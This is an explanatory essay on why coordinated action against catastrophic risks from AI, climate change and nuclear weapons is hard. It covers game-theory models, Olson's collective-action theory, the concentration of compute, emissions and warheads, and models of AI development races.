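# Why coordinated action on AI, climate and nuclear risks is hard: a few powerful actors, many bystanders

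## What is a collective-action problem, and when does it apply to catastrophes?

A collective-action problem arises when each party, acting in its own interest, helps produce an outcome that all of them like less than one they could reach together. In overfishing, a familiar example, each crew gains from a bigger catch, but together the crews deplete the fish. Economists and political scientists developed much of the theory with unions, cartels and taxpayers in mind, and later writers applied it to global dangers such as advanced artificial intelligence (AI), climate change and nuclear war.

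A few companies and governments make the decisions that create or remove most of the risk from AI, climate change and nuclear weapons. They build the most capable AI systems, extract most of the fossil fuel and own all the nuclear weapons. Nearly everyone else is a bystander who faces the danger but has little or no influence over the people who create it.

Writers disagree about how bad an event must be to count as a global catastrophe. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024) sets the threshold at the loss of at least a tenth of the world's population, or about 800 million people today. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković set it far lower. They held that ten million deaths or ten trillion dollars of losses would surely qualify and that ten thousand deaths would not, and they left the range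 in between vague. Baum and Barrett, who founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, give no number and refer to significant harm to global human civilization. A looser definition, a risk of serious harm to human well-being on a worldwide scale, works best for comparing AI, climate and nuclear risks, because a threshold of a tenth of humanity would include a large nuclear war but leave much of climate change in dispute.

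Safety from such a catastrophe is a public good, meaning that no one can be excluded from it and one person's benefit does not reduce another's. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues sort goods by these two tests in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. A cross-border oil reserve fails both. Ocean fish are open to everyone but can run out, while a satellite network can exclude people who don't pay but is not depleted by use. A stable climate and a low risk of world war pass both tests. Everyone benefits when a nuclear war is avoided, and a Bolivian's safety does not reduce a Norwegian's. The computing power and specialists needed to produce safety are not public goods, because they are scarce and those who control them can withhold them.

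Because nobody can be excluded from the safety, everyone is tempted to enjoy it while leaving others to provide it. Economists call this free riding. The same problem affects those who cause the danger. A company that skips a safety test saves the whole price of the test but bears only part of the added risk. The rest is an externality, a harm or benefit of an action that falls on people other than the one who acts. Blomquist and colleagues expect markets to supply too little AI safety for this reason.

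### Three games

Game theorists reduce such situations to two players, A and B, with two choices each. The tables below use payoffs from lecture slides published by MIT OpenCourseWare. Each cell lists A's payoff first and B's second, on a scale from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). A player cooperates by holding back, for instance by not building a weapon, and defects by going ahead.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B cooperates | B defects |
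|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A defects | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

| Stag hunt | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

| Chicken | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| A defects | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists predict what rational players will do by looking for an equilibrium, which *A Primer on Game Theory* defines as an outcome where each side's choice is its best response to the other's. Neither side can then do better by changing its choice alone.

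The prisoner's dilemma has one equilibrium, in which both players defect. If B cooperates, A gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 2 by defecting and 1 by cooperating. A therefore does better by defecting whatever B does, and the same is true for B. They end up with 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated. Trust doesn't solve this, because A still gains by defecting when certain that B will cooperate.

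The stag hunt is named after Rousseau's image of hunters who can bring down a stag together or run off singly after smaller game. It is a coordination game, in which each party wants to do what the other does. It has two equilibria: both cooperate and get 4 each, or both defect and get 2 each. Which one the players reach depends on what they expect of each other. If the payoffs are treated as amounts and *p* is the chance that B cooperates, A expects 1 + 3*p* from cooperating and 2 + *p* from defecting, so A does better by cooperating when *p* is above one half. The players therefore need only trust each other to cooperate, and inspections that let each side see what the other is doing can be enough.

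In Chicken, two drivers head straight at each other. The worst outcome comes when neither swerves, so each prefers to swerve if the other will not. In each of the two equilibria, one driver swerves and the other goes straight. A's calculation from the stag hunt is therefore reversed, and cooperating is A's better choice only when *p*, the chance that B cooperates, is below one half. Each driver wants to appear unable to swerve, but if both make themselves unable to, they end up in a crash that neither wanted.

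The choice of payoff table matters, and people often make it carelessly. The MIT slides present the Cold War arms build-up as a prisoner's dilemma because neither superpower could be sure the other was not building. But that kind of doubt drives defection in a stag hunt, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma both would have kept building even with perfect information. *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* argues further that both games are usually inadequate models of conflict between states, and that the general problem of enforcing agreements without a world government needs better ones. That seems right as a warning against basing policy directly on a two-by-two table, but the tables still help separate two obstacles, temptation and mistrust, which need different remedies.

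### Why numbers matter

Two-player games leave out the number of players, the main concern of the American economist Mancur Olson. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) argued against a belief then common across the social sciences, that people who share an interest will act on it. A farmer who would gain from a tariff benefits from it if it passes, whether or not he paid dues to the lobby for it, and his dues alone will not decide the matter, so he keeps his money. In a large group everyone reasons like this, even when they all agree on the goal and how to reach it.

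Suppose a good is worth *V* to a whole group and costs *C*, and one member gets a fraction *F* of the group's benefit. If that member buys the good alone, the member's net gain is *FV* − *C*, which is positive when *F* is greater than *C*/*V*. If the good is worth 100 to the group and costs 20, any member who gets more than a fifth of the benefit will buy it alone. In a group of ten equal members, each gets only a tenth, so none will. Olson (2008), in *collective action*, an entry in a dictionary of economics, gives the case of a million equal members, where each gets a millionth of the benefit of whatever he does for the group.

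Even a member who contributes will stop too early. They add to the good only until their own share of the next unit's value equals that unit's cost. A member who receives a quarter of the benefit therefore stops when another unit would still bring the group benefits worth four times its cost. Members with smaller shares then use what the largest has provided and add nothing, which Olson called the "exploitation" of the great by the small.

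From this, Olson distinguished three kinds of group. A privileged group has at least one member who gains enough from the good to provide it alone, so the good will probably be provided. A latent group is so large that no member's contribution makes a noticeable difference to any other member. It will not act without what Olson called selective incentives, which reward or punish individual members according to whether they contribute, such as compulsory union membership. An intermediate group has no member who gains enough to provide the good alone, but it is small enough for members to notice who shirks. Olson thought theory could not determine whether such a group would provide the good. Larger groups also need more organising before they can achieve anything.

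A privileged group can still fail to provide a public good. Olson mentions in a footnote the case where every member would provide the good alone if it had to, but each holds off because it believes another will. This is a game of chicken in which providing the good corresponds to swerving. Olson was also sceptical of pledges that bind only if everybody signs, which treaty-makers often use. Such a pledge stops free riding, but it lets any member hold out for a bribe, and every member can see this.

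Under this theory, AI developers, fuel producers and nuclear-armed governments should find it comparatively easy to organise, whether to protect their business or to agree on limits, because they are few and have large stakes. The billions of bystanders are a latent group, like consumers and the unemployed, whom Olson found organised almost nowhere. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that states may form a privileged group for AI safety, in which great powers set standards for their own reasons and everyone else benefits. They add that great powers acting separately may also speed up the race between them.

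Olson's theory overpredicts selfishness. The political scientist Ostrom recounts that it became known as the "zero contribution thesis", though the label is unfair to Olson, who exempted small groups from the start. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) starts from the observation that people free ride far less than the traditional theory implies. So the theory is a better guide to which groups will struggle than to whether anyone will contribute at all. Harrison and Hirshleifer attributed the overprediction to a wrong assumption in the theory about how contributions combine.

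### How contributions add up

Economists traditionally assumed that the supply of a public good is the sum of what each member of a group contributes. Hirshleifer (1983) described two other rules in *From weakest-link to best-shot*. Under the weakest-link rule, the group gets only as much as its smallest contributor provides. Under the best-shot rule, it gets as much as its largest contributor provides. If three states contribute 5, 3 and 0 units, the group has 8 units under the sum rule, 0 under weakest-link and 5 under best-shot.

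The economists Todd Sandler and Scott Barrett applied these distinctions to goods that cross borders. Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* gives each of the three kinds a chapter, and Anomaly (2009), a review of the book, lists the standard examples. Deflecting an asteroid is a best-shot good, because one capable country can do it for everyone. Eradicating polio is a weakest-link good, because it takes every country. Slowing climate change depends on the sum of all countries' efforts, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, and Monaco emits too little to matter much whether or not it makes cuts.

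The rule for combining contributions can determine which game the players are in. Suppose full safety is worth 4 to each of two states, and a state gives up 3 to contribute. Under the sum rule, one contribution provides half of full safety.

| How efforts combine | Both contribute | Only A contributes | Neither contributes | Resulting game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1, 1 | −1, 2 | 0, 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
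| Weakest link | 1, 1 | −3, 0 | 0, 0 | Stag hunt |
| Best shot | 1, 1 | 1, 4 | 0, 0 | Chicken |

Apart from a few ties, these are the three games above, with the same costs and benefits throughout. Under weakest link, a shirker gains nothing, because shirking destroys the good it hoped to enjoy for free. So Hirshleifer found that groups fall short of the ideal by less under weakest link than under the sum rule, and by more under best shot. He thought this explained why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when survival may depend on each person doing their duty. Harrison and Hirshleifer's experiments, in which players moved one after another, strongly confirmed this ordering. But the result is reassuring only if everyone is willing and able to contribute, since a single collapsed state can prevent polio from being eradicated.

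Restraint in AI and in nuclear use resembles the weakest link. A single launch breaks the peace however careful the other nuclear states have been, and Blomquist and colleagues point out that unsafe AI development in any one place could endanger everyone. Emissions differ, since one country's cuts still reduce warming when its neighbour burns more coal. (Other parts of AI safety follow other rules. A breakthrough in proving that software behaves as intended would be a best shot, and common testing standards need many contributors.)

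The resemblance is imperfect in two ways. First, restraint by only some actors still reduces the risk, which it would not do under a strict weakest-link rule. If ten actors each have an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the total risk is about 9.6 per cent, and if one of them halves its own chance, the total falls to about 9.1 per cent. Second, and more important, defecting may bring a large reward. A government that neglects polio vaccination only saves some money, whereas an AI developer that presses on while its rivals pause may win a commanding lead, and models of the AI race depend on that prize. If the private reward for defecting is large enough, the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma again, even though the danger still depends on the least careful actor. This is a good reason to separate mutual restraint from weakest links, as Barrett did by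 giving mutual restraint, "agreeing what states ought not to do", its own chapter. *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (de Neufville, 2021), which summarises a primer written with Seth Baum, likewise treats the split between converging and diverging interests as one of the most important distinctions for AI.

### When do rational states let a catastrophe happen?

Free riding seems far less rational when the survival of one's own country is at stake than when the shared good is a street lamp. In *Collective Action to Avoid Catastrophe*, Barrett (2016) asked when rational players will guarantee a catastrophe that they could avoid and would collectively be better off avoiding, when they will act together to prevent one, and which circumstances look important but make no difference. Most of the article concerns climate change, but it also applies the approach to drug resistance, nuclear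 arms control and the millennium bug, the date fault that threatened computers at the turn of 2000.

An example shows how the bad case can arise. Ten states would each lose 100 in a catastrophe. A state that exercises restraint gives up 10 and lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4 percentage points. Its own expected gain is only 4, so it does not exercise restraint, even though doing so would be worth 40 to the ten states together. Higher stakes would lead a state to act alone only if its own loss in a catastrophe exceeded 250.

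Suppose instead that the catastrophe lies beyond a known threshold and that all ten states must hold back to avoid crossing it. If the other nine do, the tenth would lose 100 to save 10 by defecting. Each state therefore has reason to hold back if it expects the others to, as in the stag hunt. Barrett (2013) found that treaties can easily coordinate countries when the threshold is certain and the benefit of avoiding it is high relative to the cost. The disaster is the same size in both examples, but in this one a state can see that its own defection would cause it.

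Some catastrophes are not collective-action problems. Nobody causes a supervolcano, and one rich country might deal with an asteroid by itself. A collective-action problem also requires that every party would rather they all stopped the dangerous activity than all continued it. If a company or government prefers that everyone race, despite the danger, its conflict is with the bystanders, and it has no failure of cooperation to resolve with its rivals.

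## Who controls AI development, fossil fuels and nuclear weapons?

Control is most concentrated for nuclear weapons and least concentrated for fossil fuels, with AI in between. Two states own most of the warheads, and a handful of American companies own most of the computing power for AI, while 32 producers account for half of the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and cement. These shares are only a rough guide to control, because the owner of a chip or a coalfield does not always decide alone how it is used.

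### AI companies and their chips

Companies train and run AI models on large numbers of specialised chips, so analysts use computing power, or compute, as a measure of who can build the most capable models. The research group Epoch AI measures compute in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip. According to its paper *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of them, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, with Google alone owning about a quarter of the total.

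The companies that own AI chips are often not the ones that build frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute from cloud companies, while Google and Meta also use their compute for cloud customers, advertising and social media feeds. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute the top five American developers were using in December 2025.

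| Developer | Median estimate (millions of H100-equivalents) | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

The medians for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. New chips take months to install, so perhaps 16 million were running worldwide by then, which gives the five about 38 per cent. Their share may rise. In an illustration from Epoch AI, two companies together start with a fifth of the world's compute, and each year their compute quadruples while the world total triples. Within five years they hold about 80 per cent.

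The ranking is less certain than it looks in the table, and DeepMind may well have had more compute than OpenAI. The estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) rest partly on guesswork, because developers rarely disclose which chips they have. They also leave out the leading Chinese developers, which compete on capability with less compute.

The imbalance is larger between countries. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72 per cent of the compute acquired since 2022 in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. The American share of new compute reached 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report on Epoch's data (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). China's share is higher by number of chips, at about 18 per cent, but many of its chips are weaker.

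Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives a lower figure for China. It found that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and compute rented abroad. Epoch's median estimate for smuggling through 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents (range 290,000 to 1.6 million). That median is about 3 per cent of the world total, so smuggling could explain much of the difference between the two figures.

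The chip supply chain is even more concentrated. Nvidia has more than 80 per cent of the AI chip market, according to MUFG's bank newsletter *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026). Its share of installed compute must be lower, because Google's own chips account for nearly a fifth of the world total. Epoch estimates that China's Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, which joins a processor to its memory and connections.

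These bottlenecks give a few governments power over everyone else's access, which the United States uses through export controls. But Liu and Turobov (2026) point out in *AI supply chain country report* that neither a headquarters nor a factory is enough by itself to give a government control over the supply chain. They divided the chain into 137 elements and found that Swiss companies occupy nine, while Swiss territory hosts only one. Vietnam has the opposite pattern, with four on its territory and one occupied by its companies.

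Control over a given level of AI capability is also temporary. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with enough chips can then run or alter the model, and the developer cannot take it back. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long such models took to match the scores of earlier closed models. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the average lag at about four months.

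Open-weight models are six to seven months behind the leading models in hacking skills, which matter more for catastrophic risk than a general score does, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. So a leading company that withholds a dangerous capability may delay its spread by only about half a year, unless the developers of open-weight models hold back too. Open weights increase the number of people who can misuse a model more than the number who can build the next one, since training at the frontier still takes an enormous number of chips.

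### Fossil fuel producers and the countries that burn the fuel

The main source on producers is Carbon Majors, a database that traces emissions to the companies that extracted the fuel or made the cement. Richard Heede of the Climate Accountability Institute first released it in 2013, and the think tank InfluenceMap now runs it. The latest edition traces half of the world's fossil carbon dioxide emissions in 2024 to 32 companies, down from 36 a year earlier (Gilliver, 2026).

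Governments own most of the largest fossil fuel producers. The top five, Saudi Aramco, Coal India, China's CHN Energy, the National Iranian Oil Company and Russia's Gazprom, accounted for 18 per cent of fossil fuel carbon emissions in 2024, according to Inside Climate News' *Half of Fossil Fuel Carbon Emissions in 2024 Came From 32 Companies*. The five largest investor-owned companies, ExxonMobil, Chevron, Shell, ConocoPhillips and BP, accounted for 5.5 per cent.

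Across all the companies in the database, *You’d Be Surprised How Few Companies Are Behind Half the World’s CO2* attributes 54.4 per cent of emissions to state-owned companies and 23.7 per cent to investor-owned ones. China's government owns five of the ten largest emitters, so there are fewer independent decision-makers than companies. Western oil companies have faced most of the climate lawsuits so far, but Eco-Business' *Asian state-owned companies dominate global carbon emissions* notes that state-owned Asian companies now emit far more.

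National statistics assign the same carbon dioxide to the country that burns the fuel. On that basis, China emits roughly a third of the world total, the United States about an eighth and India about a twelfth. Together they emit more than half. These shares cannot be added to the producers' shares, because that would count the same emissions twice. For example, when a Chinese power station burns Indonesian coal, Carbon Majors assigns the emissions to the mining company, while national statistics assign them to China.

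InfluenceMap's *The Carbon Majors Database* counts the emissions from each producer's own operations and from burning the fuel it sells. Customers burning the fuel account for by far the larger share, so no producer controls all the emissions listed under its name.

If Saudi Aramco stopped selling a million barrels of oil a day, the price would rise, some customers would use less and rival producers would pump more. If the rivals replaced 600,000 of those barrels, the world would burn only 400,000 fewer, although Carbon Majors had attributed the full million to Aramco. These figures are invented, but the direction of the effect is standard economics. When more producers cut output together, fewer are left to replace the lost oil.

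The oil industry argues that it bears no responsibility for these emissions because the world needs its fuel to grow. Emmett Connaire, who co-wrote the Carbon Majors report, rejects this in DeSmog's *Just 36 Companies Drove Half the World's Climate-Altering Emissions in 2023* (2025), arguing that the same companies are among the strongest opponents of climate policy. His objection has some force, since a company that merely met demand would have no reason to fight rules that reduce it. Gilliver also links many of the highest-emitting state-owned companies to the blocking of a plan to phase out fossil fuels at COP30, the 2025 UN climate summit.

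But Connaire's reply concerns blame and political influence. It does not address how much carbon dioxide any one producer could prevent by stopping production. InfluenceMap's *About Carbon Majors* emphasizes using the database to hold producers to account, and the database is better suited to that than to measuring how much control they have.

### Nine nuclear arsenals

Nuclear weapons have the fewest owners of the three. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimates the size of the nine arsenals as of January 2026. Deployed warheads are those on missiles or at bases with operational forces. The stockpile includes these and warheads in storage, and the total also includes retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.

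| State | First test | Deployed | Stockpile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1949 | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1945 | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 1964 | 34 | 620 | 620 |
| France | 1960 | 280 | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 1952 | 120 | 225 | 225 |
| India | 1974 | 12 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 1998 | 0 | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | unknown | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 2006 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
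| World | | 4,012 | 9,745 | 12,187 |

Russia and the United States own almost 86 per cent of all nuclear warheads and about 83 per cent of the usable ones. Their share is shrinking slightly as other arsenals grow. The United States also keeps an estimated 100 to 120 nuclear bombs at air bases in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Türkiye and possibly Britain. They stay in American custody, so the host countries cannot use them on their own.

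In each nuclear-armed state, very few people can order a launch. The American president can do so without anyone's consent. The decision also belongs to the president in France and Russia, and to the prime minister in Britain. A 2022 North Korean law gives Kim Jong Un sole command. China's top leadership exercises its authority through the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. India and Pakistan each assign the decision to a council under the prime minister, though generals have great influence over Pakistan's council. Israel does not acknowledge that it has nuclear weapons and has published no launch procedure.

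### How the three cases compare

A large share means something different for fossil fuels, nuclear weapons and AI, because emissions add up, while a single nuclear launch or unsafe AI system might be enough to cause a catastrophe. A fuel producer's share roughly measures how much of the problem comes from its fuel, before allowing for rivals who would replace that fuel. North Korea owns about 0.5 per cent of the warheads but could still start a nuclear war. A developer's share of compute indicates how likely it is to reach a dangerous capability first, but it is not safe to ignore developers with small shares.

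Of the three fields, nuclear weapons are the hardest for newcomers to enter, and only North Korea has joined the nuclear states since 1998. Frontier AI is open to newcomers but expensive. OpenAI alone committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, though a developer content to stay a few months behind can spend much less. A country with an untapped coal or oil deposit can start producing with familiar technology, and it gains most from doing so when other countries hold back and prices rise.

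Outsiders can observe fossil fuel production fairly well, because companies measure and sell what they extract. AI data centres are large and use noticeable amounts of electricity, but outsiders cannot easily tell what the chips inside are doing, or even where all the chips went. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, a gap consistent with smuggling.

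Satellites can photograph missile silos but not the warheads inside them. Kristensen and Korda could not confirm whether China had armed the missiles in its new silo fields or whether Russia had moved warheads to Belarus. Monitoring became harder in 2023, when Russia and then the United States stopped supplying data under New START, the last treaty limiting their strategic weapons. The treaty expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

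The cases differ most in speed. Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads are on high alert, and SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) reports that nearly all belong to Russia and the United States. The US Defense Department believes China's satellites can detect a missile launch within 90 seconds and that the warning reaches a command centre within three to four minutes. Climate damage builds up over decades, which leaves time to correct mistakes but also to postpone action. Nobody knows how fast an AI catastrophe would unfold, and estimates range from a sudden loss of control to a slow erosion of human influence.

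Having fewer decisive actors may make agreement easier, although Luke Kemp, a researcher on catastrophic risk, argues that concentrated power is the cause of the danger. The table lists the number of actors alongside the other features that affect whether restraint can last.

| | Frontier AI | Fossil fuels | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive actors | About five American companies, a few Chinese ones and the two governments | 32 producers for half of emissions; three countries burn more than half | Nine governments, with one leader deciding in several |
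| Private gain from the dangerous activity | Very large: revenue and perhaps a lasting lead | Very large: sales, tax income and energy | Security and status rather than money |
| Ease of entry for newcomers | Hard at the frontier, much easier a few months behind | Easy for anyone with a deposit | Very hard |
| Ease of observation | Data centres visible, their use mostly hidden | Good | Launchers visible, warheads mostly hidden |
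| Speed of harm | Unknown, possibly fast | Decades | Minutes to hours |

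## Why do AI developers who fear catastrophe keep racing?

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that places the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The New York Times, in *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories from the field and noted that they were warning about a technology they were building themselves, and they continued to build it after signing.

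Some signatories may have thought the danger remote, but a developer can be worried and well informed and still cut corners on safety. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, describes a developer that expects a rival to deploy an unsafe system, believes its own would be less dangerous, and hurries to deploy first, which gives the rival a reason to hurry too. Game theorists have tried to formalize this reasoning, and they disagree about whether a greater danger would slow the race.

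### How much safety a team gives up to win

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the AI first. The risk of disaster then depends only on the winner's safety level. At a level of 0.7, the AI has a 70 per cent chance of working and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

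The number *µ* measures how much skill matters compared with recklessness. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score. When *µ* is 10, that is rarely enough to overtake a more capable team, but when *µ* is 0.5, a team that drops every precaution beats any fully careful team.

Teams also differ from a single cautious planner in caring who wins. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. It does not mind who builds the AI if *e* is 0, and regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster if *e* is 1.

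Suppose first that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *s* to it and a rival's win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so it gains *se* by winning in a rival's place, and its expected gain from cutting safety is *εse*/*µ*. But if the team would have won anyway, its AI is now more likely to fail, which brings an expected loss of *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = *µ*/(*en*). If *µ* is at least *en*, they take full precautions.

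With five teams, an enmity of 1 and *µ* equal to 2, each team chooses a safety level of 2/5, so the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. Halving the enmity doubles the safety level to 0.8 and cuts the chance of disaster to 20 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the cases where each team knows its own capability and where everyone knows everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when *µ* is 2:

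| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity both raise the risk here, but the effect of information is more surprising. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team always wins, and its lead over the runner-up determines how safely it wins. Suppose the lead is 0.3 and the enmity is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up could win by choosing just under 0.2, and would do so because it prefers a chance of success of almost 20 per cent to none. The leader therefore cuts its own safety to 0.3. The runner-up could then win only by abandoning all precautions, which would gain it nothing, so the leader wins with a 70 per cent chance of disaster.

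When teams know only their own capability, strong teams stay fairly careful while weak teams take more risks. Adding teams can then reduce the risk of disaster, because a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors. With an enmity of 0.5 and *µ* equal to 6, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from about 2.1 to 0.5 per cent.

In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to complete ignorance, since they knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. Developers can now compare their models on public benchmarks, and the best open-weight model trails the closed ones by about three months. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, short leads are dangerous when every team can see them. But every team in that model must race and can choose only how carefully, so it cannot show whether teams would agree to stop.

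These teams are more careful when a disaster would be worse for them. Suppose a team values winning at 100 and a rival's success at 0. If it also values a disaster at 0, its enmity is 1. If it values a disaster at -100, a rival's success lies halfway between the best and worst outcomes, and its enmity is only 0.5. For five teams that don't know their own or each other's capabilities, this reduction in enmity lowers the chance of disaster from 60 to 20 per cent. A more recent model gives the opposite result.

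### Why a bigger disaster might not deter

The finance scholar David Tan studied the last step of the race, when a developer could deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, compares two options: deploying first, or waiting while the rival deploys. Let *V* be the value of the prize, *I* the cost of deploying, π the chance that the AGI is safe and *D* the cost of a disaster to each side. If the winner takes everything, the options are worth:

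- Deploying first: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- Waiting while the rival deploys: −(1 − π)*D*

The disaster term is the same in both lines, because an unsafe AGI harms everyone no matter who built it. Subtracting the second line from the first therefore leaves π*V* − *I*, so a developer deploys whenever *V* is greater than *I*/π, however large the disaster *D* would be.

Suppose the prize is worth 20, deploying costs 8 and the AGI is safe with a probability of 80 per cent.

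| | Disaster costs each side 100 | Disaster costs each side 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy first | −12 | −192 |
| Wait while the rival deploys | −20 | −200 |
| Advantage of deploying first | 8 | 8 |

In both columns, the developer expects to lose by deploying but to lose more by waiting. Tan calls this range of cases the "suicide region". If the loss from a disaster is 100, a developer deploys once the prize is worth more than 10. The prize would have to exceed 35 for the developer to expect a net gain from deploying, and 60 for the two rivals to expect a combined gain. Tan counts only the rivals' losses, so including bystanders' losses would raise the threshold of 60 further.

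The incentive to race grows if each developer thinks it is more careful than its rival. Suppose a developer puts its own chance of building safe AGI at 80 per cent and its rival's at 70 per cent. By its own estimate, going first also cuts the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points, which is worth 10 if the loss from disaster is 100, and 100 if the loss is 1,000. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium". It gives the developers most afraid of catastrophe the strongest reason to go first. With a loss of 100, the premium alone exceeds the cost of deploying, so a developer would go ahead even if the prize were worth nothing. Tan finds this way of thinking in public remarks by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who cannot all be the most careful.

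Tan concludes that a "warning shot", a limited AI disaster that frightens everyone, would not slow the race by itself. It would raise developers' estimates of *D*, the size of the disaster, but *D* cancels, and the saviour premium could even make them speed up. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because the probability of disaster still matters when a developer whose AGI is unsafe wins no prize. If an accident persuaded developers that the chance of safe AGI was 40 per cent rather than 80, the prize would have to exceed 20 before they deployed, twice as much as before. So an accident that showed safety methods to be unreliable could slow the race somewhat.

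### When danger makes restraint possible

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), of the American research institute RAND, reach a more hopeful result in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. In their model, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and a faster one with less attention to risk. The first to build AGI receives *A* and the second receives a smaller amount, *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country still comes first with probability *x*, which is less than one half. If either country accelerates, both bear a shared loss, *c*, from the added danger.

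Accelerating therefore raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). Let *A* be 100, *B* 20 and *x* one quarter, so that this gain is 20. A country's payoffs then depend on the shared cost as follows:

| | Shared cost of 10 | Shared cost of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither accelerates | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates alone | 70 | 50 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |
| Only the rival accelerates | 30 | 10 |

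With a shared loss of 10, each country does better to accelerate whatever its rival does, so the two are in a prisoner's dilemma. With a shared loss of 30, a country does better to hold back if its rival holds back, and the game becomes a stag hunt. The game changes once the loss exceeds 20, the gain from accelerating. Here a larger danger does help, because it removes the incentive to accelerate while the rival is holding back.

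It does not remove the need for trust. Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back, and *c* the shared harm. Accelerating always brings a gain of 20, but it adds the shared harm only if the rival holds back, because otherwise the danger already exists. Holding back is therefore better when *p* × *c* is greater than 20. If the shared harm is 30, a country needs to be more than two-thirds sure that its rival will hold back. If the shared harm is 200, it needs to be just over 10 per cent sure. But if *p* is zero, no harm is large enough to make holding back better. Tan reaches the same result in a different game.

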